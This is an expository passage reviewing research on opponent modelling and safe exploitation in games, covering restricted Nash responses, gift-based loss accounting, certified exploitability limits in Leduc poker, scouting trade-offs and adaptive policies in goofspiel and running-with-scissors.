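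More recent work shows the same kind of learning against other players. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained agents on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose 100 times whether to cooperate or defect. Each opponent followed a random rule that set its chance of cooperating in the first round and after each possible outcome of the previous round. The agents weren't told which opponent they faced, but within an episode they worked out how it behaved and moved to a best response. This is evidence that networks can learn to identify opponents, but because the game isn't zero-sum, it doesn't show how they would fare against an adversary. A transformer, the architecture behind most language models, can identify an opponent by attending to its past behaviour, and *StratFormer* (Caen and colleagues,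 2026) uses one this way in games with hidden information.

### One network for every prior

A network trained this way learns the best response to one prior over opponents. If the player later has reason to expect different opponents, the network still starts from the prior it was trained on. Ordinary PSRO has the same limitation, because it trains best responses only to the few mixtures its solver produces.

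Liu and colleagues' network avoids this because it takes the prior as an input. Their method, simplex-NeuPL, also uses that one network to play every policy in the population. Each member is the network with one particular mixture as its input, and it plays the best response it has learned to that mixture. Training repeats these steps:

1. With probability ε, draw a random prior over the population from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates sets of probabilities that add up to one. Otherwise, take one of the mixtures chosen by the solver.
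2. At the start of each episode, draw an opponent from this prior.
3. Give the network the prior as an input, but not the opponent's identity, and train it to earn more.
4. Estimate the payoffs between members of the population from time to time, and update the solver's mixtures.

During training, the prior given to the network always matches how often each opponent appears, so the network learns to rely on it. The player can then enter any belief about the population without retraining, or equal probabilities if it has no information.

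In goofspiel, Liu and colleagues could compare the network with an exact best response. The network earned almost as much as the best response when they gave it the true prior. When they gave it equal probabilities instead, it earned markedly less, about as much as the equilibrium mixture. This disadvantage shrank as the true prior became more even. In running-with-scissors, the network given equal probabilities did much better than the mixture.

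They also checked whether the network contained a posterior over opponents. A second, smaller network received the prior and the first network's internal representation of the game so far, and learned to predict which opponent was playing. The researchers blocked its training signal from reaching the first network, so the prediction task couldn't change what the first network learned. Before the first bid, the predictions matched the prior. As the game went on, they closely followed the exact posterior. When the network started from equal probabilities instead of the true prior, the predictions quickly approached the posterior.

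The second network might have calculated the posterior itself from a good record of past moves, so this result doesn't prove that the main network had done so. Mikulik and colleagues found that even untrained networks can hold such a record, because a large random network tends to store each history in a distinct form. The payoffs were close to those of an exact best response, which is better evidence that the main network used what it had learned about the opponent. The goofspiel network also had no memory of its own, since it received the full history at every turn. Liu and colleagues used a recurrent network for running-with-scissors, but they had no exact posterior to compare it with.

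To find out whether the random priors were necessary, Liu and colleagues varied ε in running-with-scissors and tested the uninformed policy against eight opponents unseen in training. With ε at zero, the policy trained only on the solver's mixtures and adapted poorly from equal probabilities. It also did much worse when every prior was random, and they suspect that it then spent too little time on the best responses that make a population strong. Combining the two kinds of prior worked better and produced stronger populations. They ran each setting only three times, so the results support using both but are weak evidence about the best proportion.

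### Identifying the opponent and responding well

A wrong belief about the opponent can still lead to the right move. In another of Ganzfried's examples, the opponent plays rock 80% of the time, but the player considers only three possible strategies for the opponent, the closest of which plays rock 50% of the time. The player's model will never be accurate, but paper is the best response to both the model and the real opponent.

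Language models show a similar gap between prediction and play. *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) tested them on a 50-round game of hide-and-seek, in which the seeker wins a round by choosing the same of two places as the hider. The opponents were programs with known internal beliefs, so the researchers could check a model's predictions directly. After training on examples of good moves, the small model Qwen2.5-7B raised its average score as seeker against one opponent from −13.5 to +2.3 per match. A version also trained to state its prediction of the opponent's move improved too, but its predictions were less accurate than a constant guess of 50%.

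OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had more trouble inferring what its opponent believed than using that information. Given only the history of play, it chose the best action in 66.7% of 54 decisions. When the researchers told it what the opponent believed, that figure rose to 96.3%. The sample is small, and newer models may do better.

*Orchestrating Level-K Policies Against Unknown Opponents in Partially-Observable Dynamic Games* (Kalanther, Bharvirkar and colleagues, 2026) found that the response itself was a problem in a game where two pursuers chase an evader across a 25-by-25 grid and obstacles often hide it from view. The level-0 evader follows a simple rule, and each later policy learns to beat the other side's policy from the level below. This produced nine evaders and nine pursuer policies, called experts, each paired with the evader it had trained against. The experts were specialised, because from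 the start of a game, an expert's win rate against its own evader was on average 32% higher than the other experts' win rate against that evader.

In the test, the pursuers faced one of the nine evaders without knowing which. At every step, an *orchestrator* chose the expert that would act next. Kalanther and colleagues compared three:

- An offline classifier learned to name the evader's level from recorded games in which one expert played throughout. It then used the expert paired with that level.
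- An on-policy classifier did the same, but learned from games in which it had chosen the experts itself.
- A reward-trained orchestrator learned which expert to choose from the resulting payoffs. It never had to name the evader.

The reward-trained orchestrator earned 11.2% more than the on-policy classifier and 19.8% more than the offline one. Some of the offline classifier's shortfall came from poor identification. Its switches between experts led to situations that weren't in the recorded games it had trained on, and its accuracy began to fall after about five steps. The on-policy classifier had trained on such situations, and its accuracy generally rose as the game went on. It still earned less than the orchestrator, which wasn't trained to identify opponents.

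Kalanther and colleagues give two reasons. First, even if a player's posterior is perfect, the expert paired with the most likely level may do badly against the other levels that remain possible, as paper did in the example with a 45% chance of rock. Second, training for accuracy treats all mistakes alike, even though confusing two evaders that require the same response does no harm, while another mistake may let the evader escape.

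The second reason applies even when the player knows which opponent it faces. An expert is trained to do well from the start of the game, and it practises mainly in positions that its own moves lead to. A policy can be an exact best response and still play badly in positions it would never reach, because they don't affect its expected payoff. If another expert has been acting for 30 steps, the pursuers may be in such a position when the paired expert takes over.

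To test this, the researchers let a classifier choose the experts for a set number of steps, then revealed the evader's true level and used the expert paired with that level for the rest of the game. The pursuers' reward fell quickly as the reveal was delayed. With a long enough delay, the pursuers did worse than the reward-trained orchestrator, which was never told the true level.

Part of that result was inevitable, because when the reveal comes at the very end, the pursuers have followed the classifier throughout, and it was already behind. The rapid fall after short delays is more informative, but the classifier may have wasted the early steps, or the paired expert may have played badly from the position it inherited. Starting the paired expert and the reward-trained orchestrator from the same mid-game positions would separate these two explanations.

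The orchestrator's choices support the second explanation. It picked the expert paired with the true evader only some of the time, and late in the game it did so no more often than if it had chosen at random among the nine experts, but it still had the highest payoff of the three. Being limited to ready-made experts also lowered its payoff little, since a policy trained to control the pursuers directly did about as well. The orchestrator needed 60% fewer training steps than that policy, not counting the steps used to train the experts.

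## The case for exploiting opponents within a loss limit

A player can also set a limit in advance on how much it could lose to a worst-case opponent, and exploit the opponent it thinks it faces only as far as that limit allows. Researchers call a policy *ε-safe* if its exploitability is at most ε. An equilibrium policy is 0-safe, while a best response to a particular opponent can be among the most exploitable policies in the game. The argument for policies between these extremes is that accepting a small possible loss often lets the player gain much more against the opponent it faces.

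In rock-paper-scissors, against an opponent who seems always to play rock, a player who chooses paper one time in five and otherwise picks uniformly at random gains an average of 0.2 per round and risks losing 0.2. The player could gain 0.4 for the same risk by starting from the uniform mixture and moving probability only from scissors to paper. Moving a probability *d* raises the payoff against rock by 2*d*, because a loss becomes a win. It raises the worst-case loss by only *d*, because a tie becomes a loss against scissors and a win becomes a tie against paper. With *d* = 0.2, the player chooses rock 33% of the time, paper 53% and scissors 13%.

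At *d* = 1/3, the player no longer plays scissors, and it gains 2/3 per round while risking 1/3. To gain more, it has to replace rock with paper. This turns a tie against rock into a win, but it also turns a win against scissors into a loss, so each further unit of gain adds two units of risk. The first 2/3 of gain adds 1/3 to the risk, and the last 1/3 adds another 2/3.

### The restricted Nash response

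*Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007) gives a general way to find such policies. The player starts with a model of the opponent and a weight *p* between 0 and 1, then solves a modified game in which the opponent must follow the model with probability *p* and can otherwise play freely. The player's policy in the equilibrium of this game is called the *restricted Nash response*. It is an ordinary equilibrium policy when *p* = 0 and a best response to the model when *p* = 1.

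Whenever the opponent is free to choose, it does as much damage as it can. The response is therefore the policy that maximises

*p* × (payoff against the model) + (1 − *p*) × (payoff against a worst-case opponent).

Suppose the model always plays rock. Moving *d* from scissors to paper changes this total by 2*pd* − (1 − *p*)*d*, which is positive when *p* is above 1/3. Moving *d* from rock to paper changes it by *pd* − 2(1 − *p*)*d*, which is positive when *p* is above 2/3. That leaves three answers:

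| Weight on the model | Restricted Nash response | Gain per round against rock | Exploitability per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 1/3 | 1/3 each | 0 | 0 |
| 1/3 to 2/3 | 1/3 rock, 2/3 paper | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| above 2/3 | paper | 1 | 1 |

When *p* is exactly 1/3 or 2/3, the two neighbouring rows tie with each other and with any mixture of them. The policy that gains 0.4 at a risk of 0.2 is one of these mixtures, so a player with a limit of 0.2 would find it by mixing the first two rows rather than adjusting *p*.

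Johanson and colleagues proved that if *p* is above 0, no policy that is at least as safe as the restricted Nash response can earn more against the model. Such a policy would have a higher weighted total of earnings against the model and a worst-case opponent, but the restricted Nash response already maximises that total. The theorem doesn't give the response's exploitability, so the player has to choose a *p*, solve the game and measure it.

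They tested the method in two-player limit Texas hold'em, a version of poker with fixed bet sizes, against seven existing programs. For each program they computed a best response to a model of it, and a restricted response with *p* chosen to keep exploitability near 100 in the simplified game they solved. All figures here are in thousandths of a small bet per hand. Then they played every response against all seven programs and a near-equilibrium program. The table gives the results for four of the seven:

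| Program modelled | Best response: against that program | Best response: average over all eight | Restricted response: against that program | Restricted response: average over all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 137 | −129 | 85 | 43 |
| A60 | 2,170 | −142 | 582 | 78 |
| A80 | 1,048 | −148 | 293 | 46 |
| S1399 | 118 | −11 | 112 | 58 |

The near-equilibrium program beat A60, a very weak program, by 93, but every best response except the one designed for A60 lost to it. Best responses depend on details of the model that don't carry over to other opponents. The restricted responses gave up much of the gain against the weakest programs but almost none against S1399, and all of them won on average.

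The near-equilibrium program averaged 56 over the same eight opponents, about the same as a typical restricted response. So the advantage comes from matching the response to the opponent. In a second test, a program chose among four responses during 1,000-hand matches according to how much each had been winning. Against two programs that none of the four had been designed for, it won more than the near-equilibrium program when the four were restricted responses, but did poorly when they were best responses. Two opponents are a small sample, and the models were unusually good, since each typically came from 5 million hands in which the modeled program played a simple opponent that called and raised at random.

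### Risking only what the opponent has given away

If the model of the opponent is wrong, a player using a restricted Nash response can finish with less than the value of the game. In *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015) asked whether a player could exploit its opponent without risking that value. Jeary and Turrini (2023) report in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* that Ganzfried and Sandholm had earlier conjectured that this was impossible, then disproved their own conjecture.

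The solution is to risk only what the opponent's mistakes have already given away. An opponent gives a *gift* when it plays a policy that is not a best response to some equilibrium policy of the player. The player keeps an account of these gifts, which starts at zero, and repeats four steps:

1. Choose a policy whose exploitability is no more than the balance of the account. With a balance of zero, this has to be an equilibrium policy.
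2. Play one game and see what the opponent did, including its hidden cards.
3. Assume that the opponent played as well as possible in every situation the game did not reveal, and work out the player's expected payoff against such an opponent.
4. Add this payoff to the account and subtract the value of the game.

The balance can't become negative, because the player's expected loss to any opponent is at most the exploitability of its policy. The player therefore expects at least the value of the game over the whole match, even against an opponent who knows the method. The balance tracks expected payoffs rather than chips, so winning a large pot through lucky cards doesn't increase it.

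Kuhn poker, the three-card game used earlier, has gifts. Suppose the player acts first and uses the equilibrium in which they sometimes bluff. If the opponent always calls a bet with a jack, the player's average rises from −1/18 of a chip to +1/9, so the account rises by 1/6.

The player now suspects that its opponent calls every bet. The best response is to bet kings and queens and check jacks, which would average 1/3 of a chip per hand. Against a worst-case opponent, the same policy would average −1/6, which is 1/9 below the value of the game. The balance is at least 1/9, so the player switches. If the opponent makes no visible mistake in the next hand, the balance falls to 1/18. That is too low for the full best response, but the player can still use an equal mixture of the best response and the equilibrium policy, because the mixture's exploitability is at most 1/18. The player has to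 return to equilibrium play only if the balance reaches zero.

This bookkeeping is cautious. An opponent who always calls with a jack gives the equilibrium player an average of 1/6 of a chip per hand. The account rises by 1/6 of a chip only when that call happens, which is one hand in six, so it grows by an average of 1/36 of a chip per hand.

Standard rock-paper-scissors has no gifts, because every move is a best response to its only equilibrium. An opponent who plays rock a thousand times in a row loses nothing in expectation against a player who randomises uniformly. A player who risks only what it has gained from gifts can therefore never depart from equilibrium, however obvious the pattern is. A player willing to risk an expected loss of 1/3 per round could have gained an expected 2/3 per round from the same opponent.

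An older rule by McCracken and Bowling avoids this deadlock. As Jeary and Turrini describe it, the rule adds a small allowance to the account every round, and the allowance shrinks as the match goes on. The player can then begin to exploit without a gift, but the guarantee holds only on average over an infinitely long match. *Balancing Safety and Exploitability in Opponent Modeling* instead uses a set of policies that very probably includes the opponent's, and guarantees an expected payoff above the minimax level only with high probability.

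Ganzfried and Sandholm's methods also need an exact equilibrium policy, which nobody has for a game as large as no-limit hold'em. Jeary and Turrini replace the value of the game in the account with the worst-case payoff of whatever policy the player starts from. The player can then exploit its opponent and still get at least that worst-case payoff in expectation.

In *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games*, Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024) apply a similar standard to each policy separately, requiring it to be no more exploitable than the one it replaces. They illustrate it with a player whose starting policy chooses rock, paper and scissors with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. This policy has an exploitability of 1/4 and loses 1/4 per round to an opponent who always plays scissors. Changing the probabilities to 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 gains 1/4 per round instead, with the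 same exploitability. The best policy with this exploitability would gain 1/2. Under this standard, the player can exploit the opponent only because the starting policy is imperfect, and a player who started from the uniform mixture would again be unable to do so.

### Exploiting within the rest of a game

A program that uses restricted Nash responses has to solve the whole game again whenever its model changes. Safe Exploitation Search, from Liu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Opponent-Exploitation Subgame Refinement*, solves only the part of the game that remains. In poker, for example, an opponent's early bets suggest which cards it is likely to hold when the next betting round begins. The method looks for a policy for the rest of the hand that maximises a weighted sum of two quantities:

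- the average improvement over the original policy, given the estimated probabilities of the opponent's cards
- the improvement against whichever of the opponent's possible holdings gives the worst result.

The weight on the average, α, controls how much the player exploits. In both parts, the method assumes the opponent will play as well as possible from this point on, so it exploits mistakes the opponent made in reaching this point but not later ones.

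Liu, Wu and colleagues compared Safe Exploitation Search with a version of the restricted Nash response that also relied on predictions of later moves. With a slightly inaccurate model and all the weight on exploitation, the restricted Nash version became 33 times as exploitable as with no weight on exploitation, and it lost heavily. Safe Exploitation Search became less than twice as exploitable and still won, but its gains were modest. Its average winnings rose from 5.2 to 6.2 when α rose from 0 to 0.3, then fell to 3.3 at α = 1.

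Ge and colleagues object that the weighted sum does not guarantee that the new policy is as safe as the old one, and that the player must guess a good α. Their method, OX-Search, makes safety a constraint by maximising the average improvement only among policies that leave the opponent no better off than before, whatever cards it holds. Libratus used a similar constraint to refine its equilibrium play.

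In tests on Leduc poker and the larger Flop Hold'em, OX-Search was consistently less exploitable than the policy it started from, even with a poor estimate of the opponent's cards. It won about as much as Safe Exploitation Search in Leduc and more in Flop Hold'em. The restricted response did better than both in Leduc when the model was nearly right, as expected of a method that also exploits later mistakes.

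### Checking a policy before playing it

The methods so far limit losses through the way they construct a response. Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, instead measure the exploitability of each finished policy and refuse to play it if the figure is too high. Their method, confidence-scheduled restricted responses, plays repeated hands against an unknown opponent, starting from equilibrium. In Leduc poker, it reconsiders its policy after 40, 80, 160, 320, 480 and 640 hands. Each time, it goes through five steps:

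1. **Detect.** The program groups similar situations into 12 pools, such as holding a pair and facing a raise, and counts how often the opponent takes each action. It puts a confidence interval around each frequency, and flags the action only if the whole interval lies more than 0.10 away from the equilibrium frequency. The intervals allow for repeated checking, so the chance of any false alarm during the match is at most 5%, provided that the opponent doesn't change and some simplifying assumptions about the counts hold.
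2. **Model.** For each flagged action, the program assumes the smallest deviation that the interval allows. Everywhere else, it assumes that the opponent plays the equilibrium.
3. **Solve.** It computes a restricted response to this model, with a weight *p* taken from a list that runs from 0 to 0.9. The weight applies separately at every decision, so the opponent in the modified game can follow the model at one decision and play freely at the next.
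4. **Certify.** It works through the entire game tree to find the opponent's best response to the new policy. The amount this worst-case opponent would win, beyond the value of the game, is the policy's certificate.
5. **Deploy.** If the certificate is at most 0.15 chips per hand, the program can adopt the policy and try a higher *p*, going up by at most two levels at a time. If the certificate is too high, it discards the policy and stays at or returns to a lower level.

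The certificate doesn't depend on the model of the opponent. If the model is wrong, the program may choose a policy that gains nothing or loses a little, but the expected loss can't exceed the limit by more than the small numerical error in the estimated value of the game.

Detection can be slow. Suppose that a player in equilibrium would raise 10% of the time in some pool, and the opponent raises 28% of the time. After 100 observations, Li and Huang's formula gives an interval of about 28% ± 23 percentage points, which includes the equilibrium frequency. After 1,000 observations, the interval is about 28% ± 7 points. Its lower end, just under 21%, is more than 10 points above equilibrium, so the program flags the action. It then models the opponent as raising about 11 points too often, although the real figure is 18. A match of 800 hands provides only 40 to 155 observations per pool.

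### Results in Leduc poker

Li and Huang tested the method against 24 fixed opponents, with ten 800-hand matches against each. Twelve were *concentrated*, meaning that they played the equilibrium except for one or two blatant mistakes, such as folding the best possible hand. The other twelve were *diffuse*, with slightly wrong probabilities at every decision. The comparison included these alternatives:

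- The **binary gate** plays the equilibrium until it suspects a weakness, then tests a best response in a tenth of the hands. It switches to that response completely once its winnings from the tests confirm a profit.
- The **simple mixture** uses the same model as the certified method. Before each hand, it chooses with equal probability between a best response to the model and the equilibrium.
- The **fixed restricted response** also uses the same model, but always sets *p* to 0.5 and has no limit on exploitability.
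- The **oracle** knows the opponent's policy from the start and plays a best response to it.

The gains below are in chips per hand relative to equilibrium play, averaged over the last fifth of each match. The researchers calculated them exactly from the policies, so luck with the cards doesn't affect them.

| Method | Average gain | Highest exploitability of any policy it played |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 0 | about 0 |
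| Binary gate | 0.034 | not certified |
| Fixed restricted response | 0.193 | 0.143 |
| Certified restricted response | 0.209 | 0.150 |
| Simple mixture | 0.227 | 2.04 |
| Oracle | 1.169 | 6.11 |

The certified method earned about six times as much as the binary gate and stayed within its loss limit. The gate also lost money overall to three opponents, because its repeated tests cost money and never produced a clear answer.

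The simple mixture earned slightly more than the certified method, but its exploitability was almost 14 times the permitted limit. A best response to a nearly-equilibrium model is often an extreme policy, because many actions are almost equally good against the model and the calculation puts all the probability on whichever scores slightly higher. Playing such a policy half the time exposes the player to about half of that policy's exploitability. The restricted response favors those of the nearly equal actions that limit the worst-case loss. Similarly, the player in rock-paper-scissors doubled its gain by taking probability from scissors instead of from all three moves.

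Most of the benefit evidently came from this way of solving the game rather than from the changing schedule. The fixed restricted response earned 92% as much as the certified method and happened to stay within the limit, but it had no guarantee of doing so. In a separate test on six opponents, raising *p* from 0.5 to 0.7 brought its exploitability to 0.248.

Even the certified method captured only 18% of the oracle's gain, partly because of the loss limit. When Li and Huang doubled the limit to 0.30 for those six opponents, the average gain rose from 0.160 to 0.234. The oracle also knows which opponent it faces before the first hand, an advantage no learning player could match.

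The fixed restricted response earned 0.370 against concentrated opponents and 0.017 against diffuse ones, a difference that is lost in the averages. A blatant mistake shows up within a few hundred hands, but small errors spread over many decisions may not, even when a player who knew about them could gain a lot in total by exploiting them.

### Decoys and longer matches

An opponent that understands the method could pretend to be weak and then exploit the response. Li and Huang tested this with a decoy that began by making large, diffuse errors, then switched to a best response once the program moved away from equilibrium. The certified program lost an average of 0.009 chips per hand, compared with 1.25 for the same program without a loss limit, which lost as much as 3.24 in a single hand.

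Another opponent recalculated its best response every time the program changed policy, so it always caused the largest possible expected loss. Across 12,000 hands of Leduc poker against this opponent, the certified program's expected loss never exceeded the amount on its certificate by more than the numerical tolerance. In the worst hand it was 0.063, exactly the amount certified at the time. Since the limit follows from a proof, this was mainly a check that the program worked as designed. Without the limit, the program lost an average of 1.79 per hand, which shows how much the limit reduced losses.

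The limit applies to each hand, so small losses can add up. A player with a limit of 0.15 chips per hand could in principle lose 120 more chips over 800 hands than an equilibrium player would expect to lose. Ganzfried and Sandholm's method prevents this because each loss reduces what the player can risk next. The decoy did far less damage than the theoretical maximum because the program never found enough evidence to use its full limit.

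The program departs from equilibrium against more opponents in longer matches because it has more evidence. With a detector better suited to long matches, it did so against one of the 12 diffuse opponents in 800 hands, five in 2,400 and seven in 5,000. Two of the seven departures at 5,000 hands lost about 0.002 chips per hand, so a confirmed deviation doesn't guarantee a profit. Against one opponent that called too often, the program earned 0.163 per hand in the 2,400-hand matches, while the binary gate lost 0.061. By 5,000 hands, the gate had committed to a full best response in one match-up and gained 0.65 per hand, compared with 0.20 for the certified method, so a player that is right about its opponent gives up a great deal by observing the loss limit.

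In other games, the program's gains depended on how easily it could confirm its opponents' mistakes. In a small version of Liar's Dice, a bluffing game that ends with both players revealing their dice, it gained 0.181 per hand, compared with the gate's 0.031. Against the opponents whose mistakes it confirmed, it captured between 67% and 100% of the oracle's gain. In a version of Leduc with five card ranks instead of three, it averaged only 0.008 against diffuse opponents. Three other opponents in that game made blatant mistakes worth at least 1.30 chips per hand to an oracle, but the situation in which they made them came up so rarely that the program gained nothing in 800 hands.

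Li and Huang wrote most of these opponents themselves. They also tried 12 Liar's Dice opponents from separate training runs stopped at different stages. The certified method did better than equilibrium play against 11 of them and never did worse, but the average gain was only 0.0065 per hand. The 12 were already close to equilibrium, so there was less to gain by exploiting them.

### Learning within the limit

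A loss limit also restricts how a player can gather evidence. A poker opponent who folds doesn't show its cards, and the player may have to make plays that lose money to learn which hands it folds. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (Guo, 2026) studies this problem. Two opponents can fold equally often while one folds its weak hands and the other folds many of its strong ones. The best responses to them differ, but a player whose policy rarely leads to a showdown could watch either for a very long time without learning which it faces.

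To separate them, the player can check or call until the cards are shown. Suppose the opponent should have been dealt a weak hand in about 500 of 1,000 comparable hands, and the player saw it show a weak hand at showdown 200 times. If every hand the opponent doesn't fold ends in a showdown, it must have folded about 300 weak hands that the player never saw.

Such probing hands must also stay within the loss limit. For each situation, Guo computes the greatest weight that an ε-safe policy can put on reaching it, leaving aside the opponent's choices. This capacity rises with the loss limit, and the first increase in the limit raises it at least as much as any later increase of the same size. If the capacity doubles, the player needs about half as many hands to estimate the opponent's behaviour to a given precision, as long as reaching the situation isn't itself the harder thing to measure.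 In an experiment with a million hands, far more than in any match against a person, the opponent folded too often in the last betting round. The player could guarantee a gain of 0.692 with safe probing, compared with 0.485 from watching public actions alone.

### Larger games

The exact certificate makes Li and Huang's guarantee independent of the model, but it also confines the method to small games. Leduc poker has 288 distinct situations in which a player must act, and the five-rank version has 780. Computing a policy took 7 seconds in Leduc and 35 in the five-rank version, and checking it took 3 and 12 milliseconds. No-limit hold'em is far too large to search in full for the opponent's best response. An approximate search might miss the most damaging reply, and the certificate would then be too low and the player would take more risk than intended.

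Programs for larger games therefore settle for approximations or weaker guarantees. In *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies*, Milec, Kubíček and Lisý (2024) compute robust responses during play by looking only a limited number of moves ahead. They had to modify existing methods for robust responses, which failed when combined with limited look-ahead. Their algorithm outperformed earlier methods against SlumBot, a strong hold'em program.

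*SafeAdapt-Poker* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) limits how far a program's action probabilities may depart from those of a reference policy, which is easier to measure than exploitability. The program starts each session with a fixed budget for these departures, and each one uses up part of it. At each decision, the program estimates how much it would gain by using some of the budget now and how much it could gain by saving that amount for later. In Leduc poker, this helped it take 78% of the valuable opportunities that came late in a session, compared with 63% for a version that ignored later gains.

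The program gained 0.072 against weak opponents there, relative to the reference policy, and lost 0.013 against its most difficult opponent. It also gained in a simplified version of no-limit hold'em, where exact certificates would be harder to compute. But 0.013 is only the largest loss against the opponents the researchers tried. The budget limits how much the program's behaviour changes, and a small change in the wrong place can still cause a large loss against an opponent who finds it.

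## What can be learned within one game before committing

A player can respond to its opponent within a single game only if it gets evidence about the opponent before it makes the choices that matter. One round of rock-paper-scissors provides none, because both players move at once. In a longer game, the opponent may reveal its plan while the player can still change its own. To look for this evidence, the player usually has to give up time, a good card or a safe position, so it has to weigh what it might learn against that loss.

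### A scouting model

Suppose the opponent has already chosen rock, paper or scissors, each with probability 1/3. Before moving, the player can scout, which reduces the player's payoff by *c*. Scouting produces a signal that indicates the opponent's actual move with probability *q* and each of the other two moves with probability (1 − *q*)/2. The player then plays the move that beats the one indicated.

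If the signal is rock, the player plays paper. Paper wins if the opponent really has rock, which has probability *q*. It ties if the opponent has paper and loses if the opponent has scissors, and each of these has probability (1 − *q*)/2. Before subtracting the cost, the player expects

*q* − (1 − *q*)/2 = (3*q* − 1)/2.

A player who doesn't scout averages 0 whatever it plays, so scouting pays when (3*q* − 1)/2 is greater than *c*.

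| Accuracy *q* | Wins | Ties | Losses | Expected payoff, and highest cost worth paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A signal with an accuracy of 1/3 is no better than a guess. A signal with an accuracy of 0.6 is worth 0.4, the same as a 40% chance of seeing the opponent's move and a 60% chance of seeing nothing. *Simultaneous games with purchase of randomly supplied perfect information* (2020) analyses games in which a player can buy a chance of seeing the opponent's choice.

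Further looks add less to the player's expected payoff than the first. One look with an accuracy of 0.6 gives an expected payoff of 0.4, a second independent look of the same accuracy raises it to 0.48, and a third raises it to 0.544. A second signal that agrees with the first doesn't change the player's move, and one that disagrees leaves two of the opponent's moves equally likely. If each look reduces the payoff by 0.1, the player should stop after one.

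Waiting can also make the response less effective. Suppose the player can carry out only a fraction *r* of its response once the signal arrives, and so earns *r*(3*q* − 1)/2. An early look with *q* = 0.6 and *r* = 0.9 earns 0.36. A later one with *q* = 0.9 and *r* = 0.4 earns 0.34, even though it is right far more often. People seem to learn this trade-off. According to *Inferring Strategies from Limited Reconnaissance in Real-time Strategy Games* (2012), human players have converged on a scouting time that balances the chance of getting through against how much there is to see.

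An adaptive player will scout at the right times only if its method counts future information as part of a move's value. *Learning to Play Against Any Mixture of Opponents* (Smith, Anthony and colleagues, 2020) describes Q-Mixing, a method that needs less computation and is designed for an opponent who draws one policy and keeps it for the episode. The player learns the value of each action against each possible opponent, then averages these values using its current beliefs. But each value comes from training against a single opponent, so it assumes the player will respond perfectly to that opponent from the next move on, and it leaves out the benefit of finding out which opponent the player faces.

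In the scouting model, that assumption makes waiting without looking seem as good as scouting. A player who knows the opponent can wait, play the right counter and earn 1, so the average over the three opponents is also 1, minus any payoff lost by waiting. In reality, a player who waits without looking still earns 0. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that Q-Mixing leaves out what the player will learn later. Their corrected version found a best response in a small grid-based soccer game, but it needs a model of how the game unfolds against every opponent.

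The scouting model also assumes that the opponent cannot affect the signal, for example by feinting. In a two-player zero-sum game, free information cannot lower the payoff a player can guarantee, because the player can ignore it. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014) explains that in other games it can hurt the player, because the others may change their play when they know the player has it.

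### Two games with different deadlines

Liu and colleagues used their single-network method, simplex-NeuPL, to compare equilibrium mixtures with adaptive policies in goofspiel and running-with-scissors.

In five-card goofspiel, the players bid secretly for cards worth 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 points, in that order. They make the first bid, for 5 of the 15 points, without any evidence from the game. After two rounds, 9 points are already decided. The last bid is whichever card remains, so evidence from the game can influence only the second, third and fourth bids.

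In running-with-scissors, players receive nearly all of their score at the end of the episode. *Options as responses* (Vezhnevets, Wu and colleagues, 2019) introduced the game, which is played on a 13-by-21 grid with 36 items, each of them rock, paper or scissors. Half of the items keep the same type in every episode, and the types of the rest are random. Each player starts with one item of each type and picks up any item it steps on. The episode ends after 500 steps, or earlier if one player tags the other by catching it in the three-by-three area in front of itself. The score depends on the proportions of each type in the two inventories, not the totals.

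An agent can learn about an opponent it cannot see from changes to the map. If rocks are missing from an area that always starts with them, the opponent has probably taken them. Vezhnevets and colleagues show an episode in which their agent crosses the map while its opponent collects rock. When the agent sees the area where the rocks should be, it abruptly changes its choice of behaviour, then collects paper and tags the opponent. Crossing the longer side of the grid takes about 20 of the 500 moves in a full game, although the opponent can end the game early.

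Discovering late what the opponent has collected can hurt a player's score, because the items the player already holds still count. Against an opponent with only rocks, the player wins if it has more paper than scissors, loses if it has less, and ties if it has equal amounts. A player that has already picked up three scissors must collect three papers to get back to a tie. Any rocks it holds don't change who wins, but they reduce the margin because they take up a share of its inventory. A player that looks around before collecting much avoids both problems.

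The evidence is useful only to a policy that has learned to look for it. Vezhnevets and colleagues trained several kinds of agent against copies of themselves, then tested them against unfamiliar opponents that each collected one type of item. Standard agents scored barely above zero. The successful design learned from its opponents' observations, which it could see during training but not during play. It usually won, but often by a small margin because self-play had taught it to be cautious.

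### How the policies compared

Liu and colleagues trained a population of up to eight policies for each game. Each opponent was a mixture over this population, with probabilities drawn from a symmetric Dirichlet distribution.

One setting of the distribution controlled how even the probabilities were. In goofspiel, the most uneven mixtures left about as much uncertainty as a choice between 1.6 equally likely policies, and the most even ones as much as a choice between 7.6. The main text describes six groups of 25 mixtures, while the appendix describes 256 mixtures at seven levels, with 32 episodes against each.

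They compared four policies in each game, three of which were the same in both:

| Policy | How it plays | Result in goofspiel | Result in running-with-scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium mixture | Draws one policy with the equilibrium probabilities and keeps it | About the same as the uninformed policy | Positive on average, but much lower than either adaptive policy |
| Uniform mixture | Draws one policy with equal probabilities and keeps it | Not compared | Much lower than either adaptive policy |
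| Uninformed adaptive policy | Starts with equal probabilities and updates during play | Markedly lower than the informed policy, with a smaller gap for more even mixtures | Much higher than either mixture |
| Informed adaptive policy | Starts with the opponent's true probabilities and updates during play | Close to the exact best response | Much higher than either mixture |
| Exact best response | Uses the true probabilities and an exact calculation | Highest possible | Not compared |

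The researchers' choice of opponents favoured the uninformed policy. They drew the opponents' mixtures from a symmetric Dirichlet distribution, so over many mixtures each of the eight policies appears about equally often, which matches the prior the uninformed policy starts with. Apart from training error and luck, the uninformed policy should therefore do at least as well on average as the equilibrium mixture in any game. Its large lead in running-with-scissors shows that a prior that is right on average can help a lot, but the near-tie in goofspiel shows that it can also help very little.

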